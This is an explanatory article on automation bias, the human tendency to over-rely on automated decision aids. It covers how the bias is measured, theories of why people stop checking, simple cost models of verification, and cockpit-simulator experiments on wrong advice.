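# Automation bias: the evidence that people over-rely on the recommendations of automated systems

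## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow an automated system's output without adequately checking it against other information. In 2023, for example, lawyers in the United States filed a court brief that cited six judicial decisions invented by a large language model, a case described in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025). The lawyers did not know the decisions were fake, but a search in any legal database would have exposed the error.

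The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave the usual definition of automation bias in 1996, while studying automation in aircraft cockpits. Under this definition, people show automation bias when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) applied the same wording to hospital software.

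This definition describes a way of working that need not lead to a mistake. A doctor who accepts a correct dose warning without checking it has taken the same shortcut as the lawyers, but no harm follows. Researchers can seldom observe the shortcut itself, so they mostly count the errors people make when the machine is wrong. Some later definitions focus on the outcome instead. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes people and organisations that favour a system's output "even in the face of contradictory information". That behaviour is easier to recognise, but the description fits the lawyers poorly, because they had not looked for contradictory information and so had none.

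Decision aids are automated systems that alert, diagnose or recommend while a person keeps the final decision. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, sets out two kinds of error that result from over-relying on them. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong recommendation despite available information that contradicts it, whether or not they checked that information. For example, a doctor makes an omission error by prescribing a dangerous drug combination because the prescribing software did not warn against it. The doctor makes a commission error by withholding a safe drug because of a false alarm, when a reference work was one click away. Verification, which means comparing the aid's output with independent information before acting, would have prevented both errors.

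### Complacency, trust and aversion

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated process less than it needs, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The crew were supervising a machine that did the work, whereas in automation bias proper, people make a decision themselves with advice from a machine.

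Complacency and automation bias overlap in omission errors, because people can miss a problem both when they leave an autopilot unwatched and when a warning system stays silent. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. The separate terms are still useful, if only because experimenters measure complacency by how many failures of a running process people detect, and automation bias by how good their decisions are.

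Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is something people do, and the two don't always match. In one of Skitka's experiments, eighty students performed a simplified flight task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time. The students who used it guessed 82% on average, so if anything they trusted it too little. All of them also remembered that the gauges on the same screen were always accurate. Yet they followed the aid an average of 3.92 of the six times that the other instruments contradicted its recommendation. A questionnaire about trust would not have predicted that. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people deciding with AI advice, adds that people may have to rely on a system they distrust.

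From here on, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The same person can do both. One source of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment even when an algorithm is known to do better. Evidence of algorithm aversion does not count against automation bias.

An older vocabulary describes the use of automation more broadly. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four things:

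- *Use* is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation.
- *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can show as failures of monitoring or as biased decisions. It therefore takes in both complacency and automation bias.
- *Disuse* is neglect or under-use, and false alarms commonly cause it. Lee and See's example is the operators who rejected automated controllers in paper mills and so undermined their benefits.
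- *Abuse* is the work of designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for what this does to human performance.

How much of the job the machine does also matters. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions a system can perform into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital system might collect a patient's test results, work out that a drug threatens the kidneys, recommend a substitute and send the order to the pharmacy. The more of these stages the system covers, the higher the degree of automation. The term "automation bias" applies mainly to the middle two stages, where the machine interprets or recommends and a person still decides. Once the machine also acts, the person only has to watch it, and "complacency" is the more natural term.

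### Why agreement proves nothing by itself

The simplest way to score people who work with an aid is to sort their decisions by whether the advice was right and whether they followed it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

If an aid only raises alarms, its silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong, so omission and commission errors both fall in the lower left cell.

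The agreement rate, a common statistic, adds up the left-hand column and ignores the difference between its rows. It cannot distinguish a careful expert from someone who accepts everything, because a careful expert should agree about 99% of the time with an aid that is right 99% of the time. Agreement also doesn't require influence. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions separately, each right 90% of the time and with independent errors, will agree on 82% of the questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%.

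Real data also include agreement that the advice did not cause. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors diagnosed Barrett's esophagus, an abnormal change in the lining of the gullet, before and after they saw an AI system's suggestion. In 61% of all decisions, the doctor was right before seeing a correct suggestion and stayed right afterward. These decisions count as agreement even though the advice did not change the diagnosis. A correct suggestion turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in about 8% of decisions. In 16%, the doctors disregarded a correct suggestion and ended up wrong, which is under-reliance that an overall agreement rate would have hidden.

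In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered alone, saw the system's advice and could then revise their answer. Researchers can therefore count negative consultations, the cases in which a person changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, measured automation bias by how often doctors changed a correct prescription to a wrong one after seeing computer advice. Twenty-six general practitioners in Britain's National Health Service each prescribed for 20 written cases, with advice that was right 70% of the time. They changed a correct prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of the 520 cases and a wrong one to a correct one in 13.1%, so overall accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. Goddard also describes a 1999 study by Friedman and colleagues in which doctors using two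 diagnostic programs gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and dropped it in 6%.

The 5.2% rate is low largely because its denominator includes cases in which the harm could not occur. A doctor can lose a correct answer to wrong advice only if the first answer was correct and the advice was wrong. Wrong advice came with 30% of Goddard's cases, and the doctors began with the right answer about half the time, so the harm was possible in only about 15% of cases. If all the harmful switches followed wrong advice, doctors gave up a correct answer in roughly one out of three such cases. Both figures are valid, but the 5.2% rate measures how often the harm occurs with this aid and these cases, while the one-in-three rate measures how people respond when it could occur. The measure that Raees and Papangelis call relative self-reliance uses the narrower denominator and counts the cases in which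 people keep their correct answer.

Negative consultation has two weaknesses as a measure. First, the aid does not cause every switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In the endoscopy study, some doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis even though the AI's suggestion supported it, and experts did so more often than non-experts. An analyst therefore has to check what the advice was. The second weakness is harder to fix, because the two-step procedure makes people work through the case before they see any advice, which is the effort that automation bias leads people to skip. The procedure can show people dropping a judgment they have already formed, but it provides little evidence about people who would never have formed one if the advice had been on the screen from the start.

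### The unaided baseline

People also make mistakes without automated aids. To separate automation bias from ordinary error, a study needs an unaided baseline, which is a measure of how people perform on the same cases without the aid.

Suppose an aid is 90% reliable, meaning that it is right in 90 of 100 cases. In the ten cases it gets wrong, operators who use it make six errors. Operators without the aid make four errors in the same ten cases, because cases that a machine gets wrong are often hard for people too. The effect of the wrong advice is the difference between the two error rates, 20 percentage points, rather than the full 60%.

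If unaided operators err in 12 of the other 90 cases and aided operators err in two, the unaided group makes 16 errors in all 100 cases and the aided group makes eight. The aid therefore halves the number of errors despite the automation bias.

Skitka's flight experiment had similar results. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18, so working with the aid caused nearly all of the omissions. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 and the unaided students to 83.68.

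Skitka reported no such comparison for commission errors. She reasoned that they are logically possible only with an aid, since nobody can follow an instruction that was never given. But people can take the same wrong action without being told to, and later researchers counted how often they do. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe in a simulated system, sometimes with correct alerts, sometimes with incorrect ones and sometimes with none.

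| Error | No alerts | Incorrect alerts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a genuine prescribing error (omission) | 49.1% | 77.8% | 28.7 points |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission) | 7.4% | 64.3% | 56.9 points |

Students working without software (the first column) missed half of the dangerous prescriptions but hardly ever withheld a safe drug. Omission errors would look like the bigger problem without that baseline, but compared with it, false alarms added about twice as many errors as missing alarms did.

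Estimates of automation bias can also fall when researchers account for how often people would make the same error without seeing the system's advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran an AI assistant in the background of every consultation but showed its suggestions to the doctor in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden, after statistical adjustment. More than two thirds of the matches in the visible group would therefore probably have occurred anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the study leaves open whether the doctors over-relied on the assistant at all.

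Baselines of this kind are uncommon. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies of errors made with automation and found that few reported whether automation bias differed significantly from a control condition. Part of the difficulty is the number of decisions needed. By a standard calculation that assumes independent decisions, a study would need about 97 wrong-advice decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 40% in the example above. If the aid errs in one case out of ten, each group would need nearly 1,000 cases to produce that many.

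### What each kind of study can establish

Experimenters usually work around this shortage by planting wrong advice. They decide in advance which recommendations will be false, so they know the right answer and can present the same cases with good advice, bad advice or none. If they assign these conditions at random, they can attribute a difference in errors to the advice. The drawback is that the aid is unrealistic. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, half of the scenarios with alerts had incorrect ones, although the students had been told that the alerts were highly accurate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises a similar objection to a well-known experiment with radiologists, in which the "AI" was simulated and its suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms. Such a study measures how people respond to what they believe is algorithmic advice, but not how often a deployed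 product misleads them, which also depends on how often the product errs and whether its errors look as plausible as the planted ones.

Simulators add time pressure, unannounced events and several things to watch at once. They are the best place to study omission errors and complacency, because an experimenter can stage a failure that would be intolerable in a real aircraft and see who notices. But a simulator experiment is only as realistic as its participants and stakes. Skitka's students had two five-minute practice runs and were earning course credit. Experiments like this can show that an aid can make people miss events they would otherwise catch, but not how often this happens to airline pilots. Experiments with AI advice have much the same limitation, since 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited lay people or online crowd workers.

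Records from systems in use, such as logs of which alerts doctors overrode, cover professionals working with real stakes and natural error rates, which laboratory studies lack. But they usually don't include a verified right answer for each case or a decision on the same case made without the aid. Often they show only how frequently people agreed with the aid, which is ambiguous because the aid may have been right or wrong. Comparing people who use an aid with people who don't is little better unless the aid was assigned almost at random, because keen users may differ from reluctant ones in skill or in the cases they see.

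Accident reports give the most detailed accounts of single events. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct what the machine displayed, what other information was available and what the crew did. This establishes that automation bias occurs outside the laboratory and shows the harm it can do. Accident reports cannot show how often it occurs, because nobody investigates the flights on which the crew followed the same system and landed safely. Larger collections of reports have the same limitation. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures, and found that reports involving over-reliance rose between 2015 and 2025. AI use also grew over those years, and without a count of uses, the rise could have occurred whether people were checking less, as much as before, or even more.

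## Theories of why people stop checking, and why better systems are checked less

Error counts show that people skip checks that would have prevented mistakes, but not why. In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey discussed three causes: people save mental effort, credit machines with superior ability, and feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine.

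One theory is that people stop checking because they are "cognitive misers", who put as little thought into a decision as they can. A clinician can accept a dose warning with one click, but checking it means finding a source, reading it and judging whether it applies to the patient. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, traces part of automation bias to this tendency. It also repeats Lyell and Coiera's conclusion that undue trust becomes more likely as checking becomes more complex.

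People also expect a lot from machines before using them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants predicted that an automated aid would outperform a human assistant by a wide margin. Later information did not reliably correct such beliefs. When the experimenters explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though they had been told that it made twice as many errors as they did.

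The argument from responsibility comes from research on social loafing, the tendency of people to put in less effort in a group than they would alone. Someone who works with an automated aid may treat it as a teammate, so a doctor who knows that software screens every prescription may come to regard checking for drug interactions as the software's job.

People can also rely on a tool they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well. They still preferred to use the tools because doing so lowered the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count this as automation bias, since the pressure comes from the institution, but the two would look the same in a log of decisions.

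### How uneventful use reduces attention

Parasuraman and Manzey also proposed a model of how attention drifts away from checking. Its steps can be illustrated by a pharmacist who reviews prescriptions with software that flags dangerous drug combinations.

1. The pharmacist develops a tendency to pay this particular system less attention, which Parasuraman and Manzey call complacency potential. It depends on how reliable and consistent the software is, how much of the task it does, and what attitudes the pharmacist brings to technology.
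2. Circumstances strengthen or weaken the tendency. A pharmacist with a queue at the counter has other uses for attention, and a tired one has less of it to give.
3. Attention moves away from the underlying information. The pharmacist opens the patient's record less often, or opens it and takes in less of what it contains.
4. Nothing bad happens while the software is right. If it misses a dangerous combination or raises a false alarm, the lack of attention results in an omission or commission error.
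5. The outcome changes the tendency in step 1. An uneventful day strengthens it, and a failure that the pharmacist notices weakens it.

The last step makes the model a loop. Each time an unchecked prescription turns out fine, the pharmacist becomes a little more convinced that checking is unnecessary, whether or not the software is reliable enough to justify it. This happens nine times for every failure with a system that is right 90% of the time, and 99 times with one that is right 99% of the time.

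Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than good experience with it did. People can therefore quickly start checking again if they find out about a failure, but someone who has stopped checking may not notice it.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) gives some support to the link from system properties to trust. In correlational studies, trust had a correlation of 0.41 with characteristics of the automation and 0.16 with characteristics of the person. In the meta-analysis's other comparisons, the standardised effects were nearly equal, at 0.53 and 0.49. Trust is an attitude, so these figures don't test whether it shifts people's attention and leads to errors.

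### Mental shortcut or misplaced trust

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two accounts of automation bias. On the shortcut account, people use the aid's output to avoid the work of looking for information, and they need no special belief in the aid. On the over-trust account, people believe the aid is better than it is, so they may follow it even after they have looked for information themselves and found evidence against it.

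Each account fits a different form of the bias. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people follow an aid without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, and strong when they have looked at that evidence and follow the aid anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence. In the strong form, people defer to the machine's output as more authoritative than their own judgment.

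Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is miscalibrated whenever it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however confident the person feels. They are replying to the objection that strong automation bias is not a bias, because a person who is unsure may be right to defer to a good adviser. Their evidence is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and worsened it 38 times, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias.

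Bad outcomes alone can't establish that. Suppose a doctor answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, an aid answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26% of the questions, with the aid right on 18% and the doctor right on 8%. A doctor who can't tell which of these disagreements the aid is right about does best by always accepting its answer, and will then replace a right answer with a wrong one in 8% of all cases. The pathologists did so in about 7%. They made more harmful changes than helpful ones, which would count against their trust, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance.

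Two other examples in the paper make a better case. In one, which is hypothetical, a loan officer accepts an AI system's high-risk label for an applicant with irregular income, despite knowing that the system's data contain too few such people. The officer had a specific reason to distrust this output, so a good general record does not excuse the decision.

The other is an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants judged whether another player would cooperate and then received advice. Among those who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% of a control group chose to cooperate anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect. These participants had already formed a judgment, so saving effort explains little of the change, and the AI label evidently led them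 to give the advice more weight.

Wrong decisions with decision aids more often seem to start with a missing check. Manzey and colleagues review earlier experiments with a simulated life-support system and report that most participants who accepted a false diagnosis had not fully verified it. Their own results suggest that people make commission errors in three ways: they look at too little of the relevant information, look at it and discount it, or look at it without taking it in. The third fits neither weak nor strong automation bias well, because an operator who opens the right gauge but fails to register the reading has consulted the evidence without weighing it.

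The two accounts may also apply to different situations. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, early work by Skitka and colleagues found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed advice that contradicted easily accessible information. When the information was harder to obtain, Skitka and colleagues argued, vigilance and effort mattered far more than belief. This makes sense, because a person who can already see the evidence has little effort left to save and only has to decide which source to believe.

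### Bainbridge's ironies

Both accounts attribute the failure to check to the person, whereas Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at the job. In the industrial plants she wrote about, designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. They then had to watch the automatic controls and take over when something went wrong, and she argued that automation itself made them worse at both tasks.

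Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

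Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After monitoring for long enough, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but operators can't prepare this way in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

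Her most far-reaching point was that supervising a machine that makes better decisions than its supervisor is an impossible task. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgment is inadequate, she asked, how can the human know which of them to accept? The task is impossible for some work, but checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. A lawyer who could not have found six suitable precedents in an afternoon can still look up whether six cited cases exist.

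The half-hour limit applies only to continuous watching for rare events, as in a control room, though people sometimes apply it more broadly. It doesn't explain why a radiologist who receives a new recommendation with every image would accept one without checking it, because the radiologist has something to do each time.

Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that light work can also produce poor monitoring because the capacity for attention itself shrinks when mental workload falls. If they are right, automation that takes over most of an operator's tasks does not leave the operator with a large reserve of attention for an emergency.

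### When checking less is the right choice

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to assuming that reduced checking is a failing, as each explanation so far has done. An operator with several instruments to watch should look less often at those that rarely go wrong, and even one who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a reliable instrument fails. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher must set a standard for how often the operator should have looked and show that the operator looked less often. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning against blaming operators, since "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

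Applying such a standard can change how an experiment is interpreted. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation and compares it with data from earlier participants. Those with constantly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, as the complacency account suggests. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The best strategy in this model was the same at every level of reliability. Other models give a different answer, so whether people count as complacent depends on which losses the standard includes.

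A simple standard for decision aids needs four quantities:

- *p* is the aid's reliability, so it is wrong in a share 1 − *p* of cases.
- *d* is the chance that a check catches an error when there is one.
- *L* is the loss from an uncaught error.
- *c* is the cost of a check.

A check helps only if the aid is wrong and the person notices, so its average benefit is (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L*. Checking is worthwhile when this benefit exceeds *c*. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses the same kind of expected-value reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure, and also includes losses from false alarms.

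Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 90% of errors, and an uncaught error takes 100 minutes to repair. If the aid is right 90% of the time, each check saves 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 minutes of repair on average, so the person should check everything. If it is right 99% of the time, each check saves only 0.9 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes, so the person should stop checking. Checking stops saving time once the aid's reliability passes about 98.9%.

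When errors are more serious, an aid must be more reliable before checking it stops being worthwhile. If an error wastes 10,000 minutes instead of 100, checking the aid that is right 99% of the time saves 90 minutes on average. High reliability alone therefore can't justify skipping checks on a drug dose or an aircraft's fuel load.

The three classic causes each distort a different part of this calculation. Mental effort makes *c* feel larger, and exaggerated belief in machines raises people's estimate of *p*. Shared responsibility shrinks *L*, because people count only the part of the loss they expect to answer for. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a software example in which a shallow review of an AI agent's code becomes a rational choice, even for a reviewer who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

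### What less checking does to the number of errors

Whether people check enough is separate from how many errors get through. If *v* is the share of outputs that a person checks, the share with an uncaught error is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v* × *d*). This formula excludes cases where the person wrongly overrides correct advice, and assumes that people pick the outputs to check at random. The table applies it to the same one-minute check.

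| Reliability of the aid | Outputs checked | Aid's errors caught | Outputs with an uncaught error | Average cost per output, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| 99% | 20% | 18% | 0.82% | 1.02 |
| 97% | none | none | 3% | 3.0 |
| 97% | all | 90% | 0.3% | 1.3 |

People catch 72% of the machine's errors when they use the 90% aid, but only 18% when they use the 99% aid. Less than a third as many errors get through with the 99% aid, because it makes so few. Anyone who measured only how people respond to wrong advice would report a steep rise in automation bias.

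The unchecked 97% aid is worse than the 90% aid by the same measure, since 3% of its outputs contain an uncaught error. Stopping the checks was a mistake, because a check at 97% still saves 2.7 minutes. But the workers may not notice a problem, because the average time they lose to checks and errors has fallen from 3.6 minutes to 3.0. They save more time by not checking than they lose to the additional errors, and they gain even more if the errors affect someone else instead.

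Even a perfectly rational checker can let more errors through after a system is upgraded. For example, when the system is 98.8% reliable, checking every output is still worth the time, and errors remain in 0.12% of outputs. Once reliability rises to 99%, checking is no longer worth the time, so errors remain in 1% of outputs. The upgrade saves time overall but leaves about eight times as many uncaught errors.

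That jump occurs because the check is all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models workers who choose how long to check. Its main results follow if, for example, each minute of checking finds half of the remaining errors. If an uncaught error again loses the worker 100 minutes, a worker who spends *s* minutes checking an output with error rate *q* loses *s* + 100 × *q* × 2^(−*s*) minutes on average. This loss is smallest when the worker stops checking at a remaining error rate of 1/(100 × ln 2), or about 1.44%.

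That answer does not depend on the starting error rate. A worker whose aid errs 10% of the time should check each output for 2.8 minutes, and one whose aid errs 3% of the time should check for 1.1 minutes. Both then leave errors in 1.44% of outputs, so the better aid only saves time. Checking should stop only when the aid's own error rate falls below 1.44%, and further gains in accuracy reduce the errors that get through only below that point. If an organisation buys a better system and still finds as many mistakes in its finished work, its workers may therefore be behaving sensibly.

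Underestimating an aid's error rate does more harm than overestimating it by the same factor. In the same example, a worker who thinks the 10% error rate is 5% checks for one minute too little and leaves errors in 2.9% of outputs, for a net loss of 0.44 minutes per output. A worker who thinks it is 20% checks for one minute too long and loses 0.28 minutes per output. *Counting the Bandages* gives the loss as proportional to *m* − 1 − ln *m*, where *m* is the factor by which a worker underestimates the error rate, and recommends erring on the side of suspicion.

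### How people come to misjudge reliability

All of this assumes that people know how reliable the aid is, but in practice they have to estimate it. In *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of checking with AI assistance, perceived reliability is a weighted average of what people have been told and what they have seen. Suppose a user is told that an aid is right 90% of the time and gives that statement the same weight as ten observed cases. After ten correct answers in a row, the user's estimate rises to 95%. About 35% of people using a 90% aid will see it get their first ten cases right, so many will overestimate it through luck alone.

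That model applies when people always learn whether the aid was right. When they can learn this only by checking, Parasuraman and Manzey's loop can badly mislead them. Suppose again that the aid is 90% reliable and a check takes one minute. Someone who checks one output in ten will catch an error in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9% of outputs. If the other errors go undiscovered, the aid appears to be right 99.1% of the time. At that reliability a check would save only 0.81 minutes, so the person concludes that even occasional checks are not worth the minute they take, although each one still saves nine minutes.

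This person reasons soundly and is neither lazy nor in awe of machines, but their evidence leaves out the errors that nobody looked for. Someone who checked 80% of outputs would estimate the reliability at 92.8%, which is close enough to the true figure that they would keep checking.

### Three meanings of "more capable"

People call a system more capable when it is right more often, does more of the task, or produces more polished output. Each of these can reduce checking, for different reasons.

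People check an aid less as it becomes more reliable, both because each check is less valuable (the checking rule) and because they have more good experiences with the aid (the attentional loop). Some of that reduction is justified. It is dangerous when the aid is reliable enough to seem flawless but still needs checking, as with the 97% aid above.

A more automated system, whatever its reliability, takes over work in which the operator might have noticed an error. An operator who did not diagnose the fault must reconstruct the diagnosis before checking a recommendation, so *c* rises. *d* falls as the operator's skills fade, as Bainbridge described.

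More automation can also make people more careful. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which some operators used an aid that would carry out its own plan unless they vetoed it. These operators spent more time cross-checking than operators whose aid only gave advice. The two groups worked under different time pressure, which makes the result hard to interpret.

People may check output less when it is polished, even if it is no more accurate. A fluent, well-organised report looks the same whether its conclusions are right or wrong, so readers may overestimate its reliability and find its errors harder to spot. Long or complex output also takes longer to check. If checking the 90% aid's output took ten minutes instead of one, each check would still save only nine minutes, so a rational person would stop checking. Uncaught errors would then rise from 2.8% to 10% of outputs, even though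 the aid was no less accurate.

*Counting the Bandages* predicts that sources, tests and other features that make output easier to verify will reduce both uncaught errors and total working time, while better accuracy alone will mainly save time. New versions of real systems often change all these things at once, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't show which change affected people's behaviour.

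### Where the theories make different predictions

The explanations overlap, but they differ on what should bring checking back.

| Explanation | Checking should increase when | This should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Mental shortcut | Checks take less effort | Correcting beliefs about the aid |
| Over-trust | People learn how often the aid errs | Showing contrary evidence while the trust remains |
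| Shared responsibility | One person must answer for the result | Replacing the aid with a human colleague |
| Parasuraman and Manzey's loop | People experience failures or have fewer competing tasks | A long run of correct outputs |
| Bainbridge's vigilance limit | Watches are short or the operator takes part in the work | Stronger motivation |
| Shrinking attention | A very light workload becomes heavier | More idle time |
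| Rational checking | Errors become costlier or more frequent, or checks cheaper or more effective | Changes that leave the costs and benefits alone |

Some of these explanations predict different effects of workload. If competing tasks draw attention away from the aid, removing them should improve monitoring, but if attention shrinks to fit the work, removing too many should make monitoring worse. Both could be true at different levels of workload, in which case people would monitor best when they are neither bored nor overloaded.

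Rational checking and over-trust are harder to tell apart, because both predict that people will check a more reliable aid less. An experimenter can separate them by asking people how often they think the aid is wrong. People who stop checking an aid that is right 97% of the time because they think it is right 99.5% of the time are over-trusting it. If they know the true figure and still stop, they find checking more burdensome, or errors less serious, than the experimenter assumed.

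## Flight-simulator and laboratory experiments on wrong advice

The first experiments on automation bias came out of NASA's research on airliner cockpits in the 1990s, when onboard computers had begun to diagnose faults as well as fly the aircraft. Researchers had people operate a simulated aircraft, made its automated systems give wrong advice or none at chosen moments, and recorded what the people did.

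### Airline pilots and false engine warnings

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave professional crews a simulated flight with a damaged engine. The automated monitoring pointed to one engine and the traditional instruments to the other. Of the pilots with an electronic checklist that automatically sensed the aircraft's state, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist.

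Crews using the paper checklist also made errors, which suggests that the situation itself was confusing, so the electronic checklist can account for about 50 of the 75 percentage points. Percentages this round can also come from very small groups. If each group had four crews, three crews made the error in one group and one did in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide almost half the time.

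Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, studied about two dozen airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The pilots missed 55% of the automation failures in their simulated flights. The alerting display also gave a false warning of an engine fire, and all of the pilots shut the engine down. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire.

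On a questionnaire after the flight, these pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had broken this rule during the flight, but many believed they had followed it, since 67% remembered confirming signs that had not been there.

The pilots with false memories may have "seen" the signs at the time because they expected them, or they may have filled them in later while explaining what they did. The experiment can't tell which happened, but in either case a pilot's own account is poor evidence of what the pilot checked. False memories may also make the habit of skipping checks harder to correct. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, people become vigilant again after a failure only if they notice it, and someone who remembers making a check has no reason to think they skipped it.

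The pilots' decision to shut down the engine is easier to defend than their failure to check. A real fire can destroy an aircraft, while a large airliner can keep flying with one engine shut down. Airlines also use simulators to rehearse emergencies, so a pilot who sees a fire warning in one has good reason to expect a fire. Aviation Today also suggests self-doubt, because pilots who have not followed events closely may assume they have fallen behind rather than that the computer is wrong. But none of this explains why the pilots did not take a few seconds to look at the other indicators.

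The 55% figure is harder to interpret, because it has no unaided baseline.

### The same events with and without an aid

In Skitka's flight experiment, half of the 80 students had an automated aid, and the other half worked without one as a baseline. Each student flew eight trials of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, or a gauge moved into its red zone, the student had to press the matching button. The aid announced these events and recommended a response.

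The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events. It failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for the other six, so it was 94% reliable on each kind of output. The table shows the average number of correct responses, with some figures calculated by subtraction from those Skitka reported.

| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
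| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Skitka did not report how the unaided students did on the six events with wrong directives, but her totals show that they made almost no errors on them. The aid therefore caused nearly all of the commission errors, just as it caused nearly all of the omission errors. The aid still raised the total score, because the students who used it gained more from the 88 correct announcements than they lost on the other twelve events.

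At the rates in the table, the aid would help overall only if it was right at least 80% of the time, assuming that students relied on it equally no matter how reliable it was.

Students without the aid answered 82% of the ordinary events correctly, but about 98% of the twelve on which the aid failed. Lenient scoring may partly explain the gap, since Skitka counted any response to an unflagged event, even a wrong one, as noticing it. Also, when the aid gave a false alarm about a normal gauge, students without it had nothing to do and so almost nothing to get wrong.

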